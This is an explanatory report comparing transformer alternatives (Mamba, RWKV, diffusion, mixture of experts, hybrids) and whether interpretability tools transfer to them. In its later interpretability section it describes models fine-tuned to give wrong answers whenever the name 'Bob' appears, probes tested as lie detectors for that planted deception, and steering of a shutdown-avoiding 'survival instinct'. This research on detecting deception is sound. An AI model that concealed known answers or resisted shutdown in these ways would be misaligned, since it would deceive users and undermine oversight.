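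The phone-book failure did not disappear with more training. Mamba-2's wrong answers usually had several correct digits in the right places, which Waleffe and colleagues call fuzzy memory. That may be enough to recall the gist of a novel, but working on a program requires recalling exact variable names.

Mamba-3 still has this weakness. Lahoti and colleagues trained a version with 1.5 billion parameters that averaged 56.4 on standard tests, a point above an equivalent transformer. But on FDA, which tests extracting information from documents, it scored 23.4 against the transformer's 58.4. The transformer did worse on texts twice as long as its training texts, where it never found a planted item. Mamba-3 still found one 88% of the time in the easiest version of that test. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that the transformer's position encoding may be to blame, which would make the fault fixable.

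### Storage space or poor selection

The proof about fixed states can't explain why NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model fails after 500 tokens. The model's state holds about 59 million numbers (56 layers, each with 8,192 channels and 128 numbers per channel), or 940 million bits at 16 bits each. A text of 4,096 tokens from its vocabulary of 256,000 needs at most 74,000 bits. The state could in principle hold that text more than 10,000 times over, so the model must be using its space badly.

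One way to test this is to give the model the name before the phone book, so that it needs to store only one number. In a small version of this experiment, Jelassi and colleagues found that recurrent models made no mistakes, even on texts longer than those in training. When Waleffe and colleagues tried it with their large models, Mamba-2 improved but still made mistakes on phone books shorter than 4,096 tokens.

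Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, traced these mistakes to selection. Inserting a marker word directly in front of the right entry more than doubled the accuracy of NVIDIA's model on long phone books. They then ran the model on the unmarked book but replaced the step sizes at the ten digits of the target number with those from the marked version. This change alone raised accuracy almost as much as the marker had. Increasing the step sizes further made the model nearly perfect, and reducing them made it fail almost completely.

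The step sizes were wrong because the relevant information arrived too late. Each layer calculates its step size from the token's current list of numbers, so that list must already reflect that the user asked about this entry. Yarden and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect this information at each layer. Without the marker, it took nearly ten layers to become clearly detectable in the token's list, and several more to show up in the step sizes. By then, some of the layers that should have stored the number had already processed it. With the marker, one or two layers were enough.

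This makes the practical weakness look easier to fix than it would from the proof alone. A different design or different training might deliver the information sooner, though Yarden and colleagues did not build a model that does this. Their diagnosis also covers only the easier task, in which the question comes first. When the question comes last, the model has to store every entry it might need.

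In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) examined how different architectures perform recall. They trained small models to read 32 key-value pairs followed by one key, and to give that key's value. To find out where a model stores a pair, they corrupted the key in the text and then restored the model's original internal numbers at one position. If the model then answered correctly, the necessary information was at that position.

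| Design | Best average probability of the right answer | Position at which restoring helped |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | The value |
| Based (short convolutions and linear attention) | 98.9% | The value |
| Mamba | 90.3% | Mostly the final query |
| DeltaNet | 85.3% | The final query |
| Hyena (long convolutions) | 29.9% | The final query |

In the models with attention, one layer attaches each key to its value, and the next layer finds the match. Mamba mostly does both jobs in a single layer, using a short convolution, a small filter that mixes each token with the few before it. Mamba failed the task when Arora and colleagues removed this filter. A seemingly minor part can therefore decide whether a design works, and researchers may have rejected other designs that lacked only such a part.

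Mamba also did best on a second task, where the related tokens form a tree and don't have to be adjacent. This is evidence against a general claim that state-space models can't retrieve information. But the models were tiny, and an agent working on a software project would encounter far more than 32 pairs.

### What transformers do badly

Transformers have trouble with problems in which a small state changes many times, such as tracking the order of five cups through a text that describes thousands of swaps. A recurrent model can store the current order and update it after each swap. A transformer can look back at every swap, but it has only a fixed number of layers in which to combine them.

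Peng and colleagues build on earlier work showing that a transformer can, in a single pass, solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input, if their gates can take majority votes. Most theorists believe that tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects lies outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved this. Peng and colleagues prove that one layer of RWKV-7 can solve the five-object problem.

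Recurrence alone isn't enough to get past the limit. Mamba and Mamba-2 are also confined to TC⁰, because their updates only scale each number in the state separately. Mamba-2 does poorly even on parity, an easier problem within the class, which asks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. A natural way to track parity is to flip the sign of a number at every 1. Starting from +1, the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 give −1, −1, +1, −1, and the final −1 means odd. But Mamba-2's decay factor is always positive, so it can shrink the state but can't change its sign.

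Mamba-3 adds rotations, so it can flip its state by rotating it half a turn. In tests on sequences longer than those in training, it scored 100 on parity, while Mamba-2 scored 0.9, which was no better than guessing. A version of Gated DeltaNet that allows negative factors also scored 100. Allowing negative factors may make large models harder to train, since Peng and colleagues restricted the range of these factors in their released models after seeing instabilities.

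These results give labs only a modest reason to replace the transformer. The proof concerns a single pass and texts of unlimited length. A transformer that writes down the order of the cups after each swap can read it back in the next pass, and reasoning models already work this way. Writing the order down takes time and tokens, but it is much harder for a recurrent model to recover information it has already discarded.

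### Diffusion language models

Diffusion models change how a model writes, and may keep attention throughout. An ordinary model runs once for every token, whereas a diffusion model drafts a whole passage and then revises all of it several times. Google's DiffusionGemma is built on Gemma 4 26B A4B, an ordinary mixture of experts. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, describe how it generates text:

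1. The model processes the prompt once and stores its keys and values.
2. Software fills a canvas of 256 positions with random tokens.
3. The network processes the entire canvas and outputs probabilities for every position. Each position can attend to those after it as well as those before it.
4. Software samples a token for each position, keeps those the network was confident about and replaces the rest with new random tokens.
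5. The network runs again on the new canvas. It also receives a blend of the embeddings of the likely tokens at each position, so it doesn't lose its earlier guesses.
6. When the predictions are confident and stop changing, the software adds the finished passage to the prompt and starts another canvas.

DiffusionGemma usually needs 12 to 16 steps to fill a 256-token canvas, though it can take up to 48, so it typically produces 16 to 21 tokens each time the network runs, while Gemma 4 produces one. The speedup is smaller than 16 to 21 times, however. Gemma 4 uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token, but the tokens in a canvas may together need nearly all the experts. If so, each run reads up to 6.5 times as many weights, and the memory traffic for weights falls only about threefold per token.

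Diffusion also requires more arithmetic, because the network processes every position 12 to 16 times. This hardly matters when a chip serves one user and spends most of its time waiting for memory. When a chip serves many users together, an ordinary model already reuses each weight across their requests, and diffusion could easily cost more per token. Diffusion therefore suits a programmer waiting for a code suggestion better than a company serving millions of people as cheaply as possible.

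Diffusion language models are fast, according to their developers' own figures. In 2025 Inception reported 1,109 tokens per second on H100 GPUs for Mercury Coder Mini, and Google reported 1,479 for its experimental Gemini Diffusion. In Google's tests, Gemini Diffusion almost matched Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small non-diffusion model, on the programming test HumanEval (89.6% against 90.2%), but it scored much lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (40.4% against 56.5%). These models are now old, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of diffusion from differences in size and training. Even so, the results gave Google little reason to rebuild its flagship models around diffusion.

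### How much better funding could change

More investment can't remove the limit on what a fixed-size state can store, but it might reduce the failures that appear far below that limit. The strongest evidence for those failures is the 8-billion-parameter comparison, which used about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOPs per model, roughly 600 times less than a 10^26-FLOP run. Yarden and colleagues also worked with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but the Mamba-3 results and Arora and colleagues' comparison of recall mechanisms come from much smaller models.

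The alternatives have also had far fewer resources. When the RWKV team announced a 14-billion-parameter model, it named GPU time as one of its bottlenecks and asked organisations to donate idle machines. Peng and colleagues' largest RWKV-7 model has 2.9 billion parameters, and they upgraded older models instead of training from scratch. Mamba-2's late recovery on MMLU shows that a short training run can make a design look worse than it is. Insufficient tuning could also partly explain poor selection and the weaker results of diffusion models, but nobody has run the large experiments that would settle this.

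Unequal funding is a less convincing explanation for the alternatives' failures at exact recall. Moonshot, MiniMax and NVIDIA could all afford to train large models without attention, yet each kept some attention layers in its large recurrent designs. Lahoti and colleagues, who include Mamba's inventors, predict that developers will use recurrent layers mainly alongside attention.

Inferior quality is therefore a good explanation for why labs haven't removed attention altogether, but a poor one for why they keep full attention in every layer. Waleffe and colleagues built a model with attention in only four of its 56 layers, and it beat their transformer on all 12 standard tests.

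## Architectural changes that frontier developers did adopt

Frontier developers have replaced large parts of the transformer since 2017. Almost all of them now split the feed-forward layers into experts, several use linear attention in most layers, and DeepSeek and MiniMax use sparse attention. Each of these changes makes a model much cheaper to run, and developers could adopt each one while keeping most of the existing design.

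### Mixture of experts

The modern mixture of experts took about eight years to become standard. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini et al., 2017) described it in January 2017, placing it between the layers of an LSTM. *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer five months later. Noam Shazeer co-wrote both papers.

A small learned matrix, the router, turns a token's list of numbers into one score per expert. During training, the 2017 version also adds random noise to the scores, which helps spread tokens across the experts. The software keeps the k highest scores, applies softmax to those alone, and uses the results to weight the experts' outputs. Suppose there are four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and k is 2. The layer's output is then

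0.73 × (output of expert 1) + 0.27 × (output of expert 2)

The other two experts never run.

Researchers had tried for years to switch parts of a network on and off in this way. Shazeer and colleagues listed the reasons it hadn't worked well and found a way around each one.

| Obstacle | Solution |
|---|---|
| GPUs are much slower at branching than at arithmetic | Each routing decision switches on a whole feed-forward network, which consists of matrix products |
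| Each expert receives too few tokens to use a GPU well | The GPUs pool their tokens and share one copy of each expert |
| Sending tokens between GPUs can take longer than processing them | Larger experts do more arithmetic for each number sent |
| The router keeps choosing the same few experts | An extra term in the loss penalises uneven use |
| Earlier tests used small image collections, which can't train billions of parameters | The new tests used large collections of text |

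Suppose a GPU processes 1,024 tokens with 256 experts, four of which run for each token. Each expert receives only 16 tokens on average, so the GPU spends most of its time loading weights. If 16 GPUs pool their tokens, each expert receives an average of 256. Uneven use of experts is a problem because it reinforces itself. The experts that the router selects more often get more training, which leads the router to select them even more often.

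A model with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity than an ordinary model that used about the same computation per word. (Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the loss was about 0.27 lower.) Another model slightly beat the best published LSTM after the same number of passes through the data, with only 6% of the computation per word. It used about an eighth of the GPU time, rather than 6%, partly because its GPUs ran at only two-thirds of the speed.

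The transformer probably made mixture-of-experts layers easier to use. Shazeer and colleagues could run their experts on all the words of a text at once only because they placed the experts between the LSTM layers. Inside an LSTM, the experts could not have processed a word until the previous word's result was ready. A transformer doesn't have this constraint during training, so a developer can put experts in every layer.

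Engineering problems remained for years. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) cites papers on simpler training, more efficient inference and dedicated software for running experts at scale. Reinforcement learning caused a new problem, because the program that generates practice answers and the program that trains on them could send the same token to different experts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that since a V3 update in March 2025, DeepSeek has made the training program reuse the expert choices recorded during generation, and that DeepSeek found this crucial for stability.

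A strong public example probably also encouraged adoption. Raschka notes that when DeepSeek V3 was released in December 2024, it outperformed Meta's Llama 3 405B, which doesn't use a mixture of experts. DeepSeek V3 also used less than a tenth as many parameters per token. Meta switched to a mixture of experts for Llama 4 a few months later.

In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues hoped to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words. Moonshot's K2 has 1 trillion parameters, uses 32 billion per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). Its successor, K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion per token, according to *Kimi K3* (2026). K3's router selects 16 of 896 experts for each token, less than 2%, but the model uses 3.7% of its parameters because attention and some other parts run for every token.

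These savings apply to arithmetic but not to memory. K3's weights take up about 1.4 trillion bytes even at four bits each, and Kimi (2026) recommends running the model on at least 64 connected chips. Mixture of experts therefore suits a company with many users better than someone with a single machine.

### Linear-attention hybrids

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, both from 2025, use linear attention in three of every four layers. Alibaba kept this ratio in Qwen3.5, and Moonshot kept it in K3. Alibaba's models use Gated DeltaNet, and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) refines it by letting each channel fade at its own rate. In the notation used earlier for recurrent layers, its update is

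S_t = S_(t−1) diag(w_t)(I − a_t k_t k_tᵀ) + a_t v_t k_tᵀ

where the list w_t replaces Gated DeltaNet's single number. The model can therefore keep a name in some channels while it clears others.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, compared a hybrid of 48 billion parameters with a full-attention model trained the same way. The hybrid did better on every task they tried, including long texts and reinforcement learning. Its KV cache was up to 75% smaller, as expected when three-quarters of the layers don't need one, and it generated text up to six times faster with a million tokens of context. According to SGLang's *Kimi Linear*, the training runs used 1.4 trillion tokens, which is small for a frontier developer. But Moonshot then scaled the design up to K3, which suggests it trusted the result.

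The comparison appeared in the same month as MiniMax's return to full attention. The two competent labs reached opposite conclusions, but they had tested different hybrids. MiniMax's used a simpler kind of linear attention and had fewer full-attention layers.

Yandex, the Russian search company, later tested KDA independently. In models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points, according to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). Yandex also trained four versions of its 80-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each, adding one group of changes at a time.

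| Version | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next architecture with Yandex's older data | 63.0 | |
| New data added | 67.0 | 3.9 |
| New architecture added, including KDA | 68.6 | 1.7 |
| New training settings added | 69.1 | 0.5 |

Better data helped more than twice as much as the new architecture, which fits Patel and Han's finding that most of the recent gains in pretraining come from data. The new architecture slightly lowered the average mathematics score at this stage. But the starting point was already a hybrid, so the table doesn't show what Yandex would have gained by switching from full attention.

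The memory savings are much larger than these gains in quality. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, report that K3 uses full attention in 24 of its 93 layers, and that each of these stores a compressed list of 512 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, the cache for a million tokens takes

24 × 512 × 2 bytes × 1,000,000 ≈ 25 GB

With the same compressed attention in all 93 layers, the cache would take 95 GB. Llama 3.1 70B, an older transformer that stores 2,048 numbers in each of 80 layers, would need 328 GB. DeepSeek introduced the compression, a component change, in V2. It makes the cache about 3.4 times smaller than Llama's, and linear attention makes it another 3.9 times smaller. The two contribute about equally to the combined 13-fold reduction.

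Moonshot also had to solve the prefix-caching problem that linear attention creates. It charges $3.00 per million input tokens for Kimi K3, but only $0.30 for tokens the server has already processed, and reports that over 90% of input tokens in coding work get the lower price. At exactly 90%, the average price is $0.57. If K3 couldn't reuse earlier work, customers would pay about five times as much for input, which could easily outweigh the savings from linear attention.

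### DeepSeek's sparse attention

DeepSeek took a different route and kept softmax attention, but made each token attend to fewer others. In V3.2, a small component called the lightning indexer first gives every earlier token s a score for the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σ_j w_j × ReLU(q_j · k_s)

Here q_j is the query of index head j, w_j is that head's weight, and k_s is a short key for the earlier token. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, which is one in 64 for a text of 131,072 tokens. MiniMax's later design for M3 works similarly but selects blocks instead of single tokens.

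DeepSeek added this to V3.1, a model it had already trained. It first froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate the existing attention weights. Then it switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. DeepSeek made no other architectural changes and used the same post-training for both models, so comparing them isolates the effect of the change unusually well for models of this size.

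The two models performed about equally well. Their ratings on Chatbot Arena were close, and the sparse model scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long texts. But the sparse model was trained on almost a trillion more tokens, which could have hidden a small loss of quality.

The indexer still compares every token with every earlier one. It limits the computation by using few heads and 8-bit numbers, but *IndexCache* (2026) points out that it still accounts for a significant part of all attention computation in long texts. DeepSeek's next model, V4, reduces this computation by merging groups of neighbouring tokens before the indexer scores them. Other layers merge much larger groups and attend to all of them. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version, V4-Pro, needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its KV cache at a million tokens,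 even though it uses more parameters.

In September 2026, DeepSeek went further than adopting a new kind of attention layer and changed how tokens move through the stack. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 20 encoder layers below 20 decoder layers. The decoder takes its long-range keys and values from the encoder's output, so most prompt tokens don't have to pass through all the decoder layers. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token to read a prompt and 16 billion to write. Information still moves only upwards through the layers, so the model has no loop.

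### What the adopted changes have in common

Developers can make most of these changes one layer at a time and leave the rest of the model alone. Experts replace the feed-forward part of a layer, KDA replaces the attention part, and DeepSeek added sparse attention to a finished model. V4's developers call its design bold but write that they kept many tested components "to minimize risk", and concede that this made the architecture rather complex. The encoder and decoder of V4.1-Flash are an exception. DeepSeek had to reorganise the whole stack to add them, so being able to change one layer at a time is helpful but not essential.

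Successful designs differ in how much full attention they keep. K3 and the Qwen hybrids use it in some layers, while DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M4 use sparse attention in every attention layer. But they all keep a stored record that grows with the text and that the model can search. Chen and colleagues make a similar argument from published scores on RULER, a set of tests that includes finding items in long texts. Every hybrid with a published score got between 84 and 95, while the attention-free xLSTM 7B got about 20. These models differ in size and training, but the gap is large, and it fits the proofs about fixed-size states.

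Models that researchers converted from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama provide a more direct test. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the converted models scored 14.5 with no attention layers and 26.8 with attention in half their layers. The original Llama, which has attention in every layer, scored 22.9, so models may perform best with attention in only some layers.

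All the adopted designs also run mainly on matrix hardware. Mixture of experts is the clearest case, since it became practical only after Shazeer and colleagues made each expert a set of large matrix products. Zhang and colleagues designed a block-by-block algorithm for KDA, and DeepSeek chose ReLU for its indexer for speed. This requirement may be getting easier to meet because AI can now write much of the low-level code. Kimi reports that an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in development.

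Lower serving costs explain the changes to attention and the feed-forward layers, but not the changes to the residual stream. K3's Attention Residuals, which let each layer weight the outputs of earlier blocks, make inference slightly more expensive. Yandex still adopted them after they lowered the loss by about 0.017 in its tests. V4 also has a more elaborate residual stream, mainly to make the model more capable. Developers will accept a small extra cost for better quality, but every adopted design that changed most of the attention layers was also expected to bring large savings.

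These conditions aren't enough to predict success. MiniMax's Text-01 met all of them, but MiniMax dropped the design because it fell short on hard tasks. The conditions better explain which designs get a serious trial than which ones last.

### Chip scarcity or disclosure

Most of the examples above come from Chinese companies, and there are two obvious explanations. US export controls limit their access to the best chips, which makes each saving in computation more valuable to them. They also publish their weights more often, which reveals the architecture.

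Some evidence suggests that a shortage of chips makes developers more likely to adopt efficient architectures. DeepSeek measured V3.2's costs on H800s, and Moonshot ran several of its K3 tests on H20s. NVIDIA made both chips for China to comply with export limits. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists the inefficiency of ordinary attention as one of three reasons open models had fallen behind. A company short of chips should be more willing to spend engineers' time on saving computation. Yandex, which also faces export restrictions, fits this pattern.

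Chip scarcity can't be necessary for building hybrids, because companies with plenty of chips have built them too. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, combines attention with Mamba layers in its Nemotron models, and IBM has released hybrid versions of its Granite models. Chen and colleagues' census of 140 published architectures included 61 hybrids, which came from several countries.

Chinese companies can also be secretive. When Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July 2026, it didn't disclose the attention layout, so outsiders knew as little about it as about a closed American model. This suggests that disclosure explains much of the visible difference between Chinese and American developers. A fair test would compare only developers that publish their designs, but most of the American ones aren't leading labs. Scarcity probably increases the incentive to change architectures, but nobody outside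 the closed labs can say whether Chinese companies change them more.

### The search for a successor

OpenAI is now openly investing in architecture research. In June 2026 it hired Noam Shazeer, formerly one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project. Replying to Shazeer's announcement, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called him "one of the people I have most wanted to work with" (Moyo, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*, 2026). OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, confirmed that Shazeer would lead architecture research (Sina, *Transformer之父NoamShazeer离开谷歌加入OpenAI*, 2026).

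Shazeer's job at OpenAI covers both new architectures and further development of the transformer, according to a report by The Information, summarised in 龙's *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”*. His appointment is therefore evidence that OpenAI expects gains from architecture, but not that it expects to abandon the transformer. He joined only three months before the release of GPT-6 Astra, probably too late to influence the model's basic design.

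Several start-ups use designs further from the transformer. Inception builds diffusion language models. Cartesia, which Mamba's co-inventor Albert Gu helped found, uses state-space models for speech. Liquid AI, which grew out of research at MIT, makes small models for phones and laptops that combine short convolutions with a few attention layers. In these markets, speed and low memory use often matter more than exact recall over a very long text, which is the alternatives' main weakness. Competing with the leading general-purpose models would also require a frontier-scale training run, which few start-ups can afford.

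## Whether interpretability methods carry over to other architectures

If a frontier lab replaced the transformer, some of what safety researchers have learned about how models work could stop applying. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computation, partly to detect when a model has worked out the correct answer but gives a false one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, reports that researchers have developed and tested interpretability methods mainly on transformers that generate one token at a time.

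How much would be lost depends on what has to carry over:

- A tool is a general procedure, such as a recipe for training a classifier on a model's internal numbers.
- A trained instrument is what the recipe produces for one particular model, such as a classifier that flags requests for help with cyberattacks.
- A finding is a claim about how models work, for example that they copy repeated phrases by using two attention heads together.
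- A research skill is the know-how to design a good experiment on an unfamiliar network.

A tool can work on every architecture even if each instrument made with it works on only one model.

### What each method needs from a model

Several popular methods need only activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. Researchers usually take them from the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV also have.

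A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something about the text, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers train it on labelled examples. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score.

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To make one, they usually run the model on texts that show the behaviour and on texts that don't, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other.

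A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. With x for the activations,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_n d_n

where each d is a dictionary entry, called a feature, and b is a constant. Each f is the strength of a feature, and training pushes most of the strengths to zero. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as French text.

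The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there. The tuned lens does the same, but first corrects each layer's activations with a learned adjustment. Both rely on each layer adding to a running total.

In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one prompt's run into another's and check whether the answer changes. This works on any network, but researchers have to know where information can travel. In a recurrent model, information also travels through the recurrent state, so copying only the residual stream can miss it.

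Other methods depend on attention. Attention patterns show which earlier tokens a head gives the most weight, and head-circuit analysis traces how heads in different layers work together. Mamba has no attention heads, although researchers can calculate similar weights from its state update.

Attribution methods are an intermediate case. They can carry over, but they need a rule for every operation in the network, so specialists may have to work out new ones. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, works backwards through the layers to divide the model's output score among the input words, and the shares should add up to the same total at every step. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) identifies three parts of Mamba where the standard calculation did not preserve this total. One is a gate that multiplies two numbers, both of which depend on the input. If the numbers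 are 2 and 3, the output is 6, but the standard calculation credits 6 to each of them, 12 in total. The new rule treats half of the output as a constant, so each number gets 3. With similar corrections for the activation function and the state update, the shares added up to roughly the right total.

### An early test on recurrent models

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three interpretability methods on recurrent models without attention. For steering, they compared a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and an RWKV-5 model with 7 billion to two transformers of similar sizes, BTLM-3B and Llama 2 7B. Mamba and BTLM were trained on the same text, so they give the fairest comparison.

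The steering test covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a wish to avoid being shut down (the "survival instinct"). Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. The researchers built a steering vector from the difference in activations at the answer letter, added it at various strengths, and measured how the probability of the behaviour changed. The largest change was about 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and about 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. Steering barely affected sycophancy in either model. RWKV responded less strongly than Llama 2 to some vectors, but more consistently.

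Recurrent models can also be steered through their fixed-size states, which transformers don't have. Paulo and colleagues made vectors from these states and added those as well. Combining the two kinds of steering worked slightly better than using either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Adding a "use French" vector to RWKV's state just before it answered was enough to make the model tell a story in French.

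The tuned lens worked on three sizes of Mamba and on an RWKV-4 model. As in transformers, its predictions improved steadily from layer to layer and were better than the logit lens's. But in Mamba's earliest layers, the lens returned the input token instead of a guess about the next one. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to the fact that these Mamba models use the same table of numbers to read tokens in and write them out.

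In the test most relevant to safety, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They then trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". A good probe would still identify the correct answer when the model gave the wrong one.

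The table shows the average AUROC, which is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Way of training the probe | Mamba | Transformer (BTLM) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
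| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive representation clustering | 0.71 | 0.68 |

(The paper's summary prints 0.52 for the transformer on contrast pairs, but its task-by-task figures average 0.71.)

The probes worked at least as well on Mamba as on the transformer. A related method, which tried to detect unusual internal activity on the "Bob" questions, did slightly worse, scoring 0.76 to 0.82 on Mamba and 0.81 to 0.85 on the transformer. Neither method would be dependable as a lie detector. The scores are also averages, and results varied widely between tasks. On Mamba, the difference-in-means probe scored 0.98 for judging sentiment and 0.49 for modular arithmetic. But Mamba was poor at modular arithmetic even with "Alice" in the prompt, so it may have had little knowledge for a probe to find.

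The results from Paulo and colleagues are good evidence that the tools transfer, at least for small models and for falsehoods that researchers deliberately trained into them. They don't show whether a probe, vector or lens made for one model works on another, because the team made new ones for each model. The team also didn't test circuit methods, which depend most on the architecture.

### Features and circuits in Mamba

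In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) tested whether different architectures learn the same features by comparing Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features at every layer of both models and recorded each feature's activity over a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they then looked for the Mamba feature with the most closely correlated activity.

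To get baselines for judging the correlation, they ran the same search between two Pythia models with different random initializations, and between two sets of SAEs trained on one Pythia model.

| What differed | Average correlation of the best match |
|---|---|
| Only the SAEs | 0.81 |
| The SAEs and the model's training run | 0.76 |
| The SAEs, the training run and the architecture | 0.74 |

Retraining the same architecture reduced the match by 0.05, and changing the architecture as well reduced it by only another 0.02. The true effect of architecture may be a little larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia and so had twice as many candidate features. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single word or punctuation mark. Features for broader themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Any feature resembling deception would probably be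 in this broader group, so the average is better evidence that simple features carry over than that safety-relevant ones do.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a much less favourable comparison of Mamba with a transformer. Activation similarity was high, at 0.78, but functional similarity was only 0.23, and just 5% of features were transferable. This contradicts the result from Wang and colleagues less than it seems to, because they measured whether features become active on the same tokens, and two features can do that while having different effects on the output. Features that activate on the same tokens may be enough for monitoring a model, but changing its behaviour requires features with the same effects.

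Wang and colleagues also examined the induction circuit, the pair of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a text contains "Marie Dupont" and later "Marie", the circuit predicts "Dupont".

Mamba uses much the same algorithm with different components. Its short convolution combines "Marie" and "Dupont", and the model stores the pair in its state, mainly in layer 17 of 24. When "Marie" appears again, the model retrieves the pair. Mamba stores the pair one token late, when it reads the word after "Dupont", and Wang and colleagues don't know why. The description of the algorithm therefore carried over, but researchers had to locate each step again, which they did with path patching, a method from transformer research that replaces activations along one route at a time.

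### Hybrids and mixtures of experts

Labs are more likely to adopt hybrids than models without attention, so it matters more whether the methods work on hybrids. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) applied probes and activation patching to twelve models, some of them hybrids and the rest ordinary transformers. The models read short lists of facts, such as "the ball belongs to Alice" and "Alice is in the garden", and had to say where the ball was. To answer, a model must first identify "Alice" as the ball's owner and then use that name to find "garden".

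Kale and colleagues copied the activations at the last token into a second prompt, where Alice was somewhere else. If the copied activations contained her name, the model should answer with her location in the second prompt. If they already contained the answer, it should give her location from the first. Repeating this at every layer showed where the model converted the name into a location. In NVIDIA's hybrid Nemotron-H, 95% of this conversion happened in the four attention layers, out of 52 layers in total. Eight heads in one layer reproduced nearly the whole effect, and the recurrent layers carried the name to those heads.

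So far this supports the view that attention does the retrieving in a hybrid model. The earlier paper *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) tested the stronger hypothesis that recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval. According to Kale and colleagues, it found that switching off the attention heads removed the ability to retrieve, and the recurrent layers did not compensate.

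But Kale and colleagues then changed only the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer, so that it placed Alice in the kitchen. In Nemotron-H, this multiplied the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" by 2.7. Four of the seven hybrids they tested showed this kind of effect. The change usually didn't alter the model's top answer, which may be why cruder tests missed the effect. So even if safety researchers inspect every attention head in a hybrid, they can't rule out that the model is retrieving something.

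Architecture alone doesn't determine whether a model retrieves facts from its late recurrent memory. NVIDIA made Nano-9B-v2 by cutting down Nano-12B-v2 and training the result to imitate the original. The smaller model retrieves facts this way, but the original doesn't. Researchers would therefore have to recheck this finding even for a close relative of a model they had already studied.

Mixtures of experts complicate interpretability too. As Barez and colleagues explain, patching an activation in one layer can make later routers choose different experts. If the model's answer changes, it is hard to tell whether the patched information caused the change directly or by sending the token to other experts. Having hundreds of experts per layer also creates far more possible routes to search for a circuit.

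However, the split into experts may make individual neurons easier to understand. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used probes to compare experts with ordinary feed-forward layers. Neurons in experts were less likely to respond to several unrelated things, and the difference grew when the router activated a smaller share of the experts. Herbst and colleagues conclude that each expert handles a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

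Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, agree that experts don't specialise in broad subjects such as biology, but argue that each one handles a collection of unrelated narrow features. They used SAE features to predict which experts the router would choose in gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open model. Their explanations detected when an expert would run about 65% more accurately than explanations based on token statistics. Probes and SAEs therefore carried over to this design.

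### Loops and diffusion

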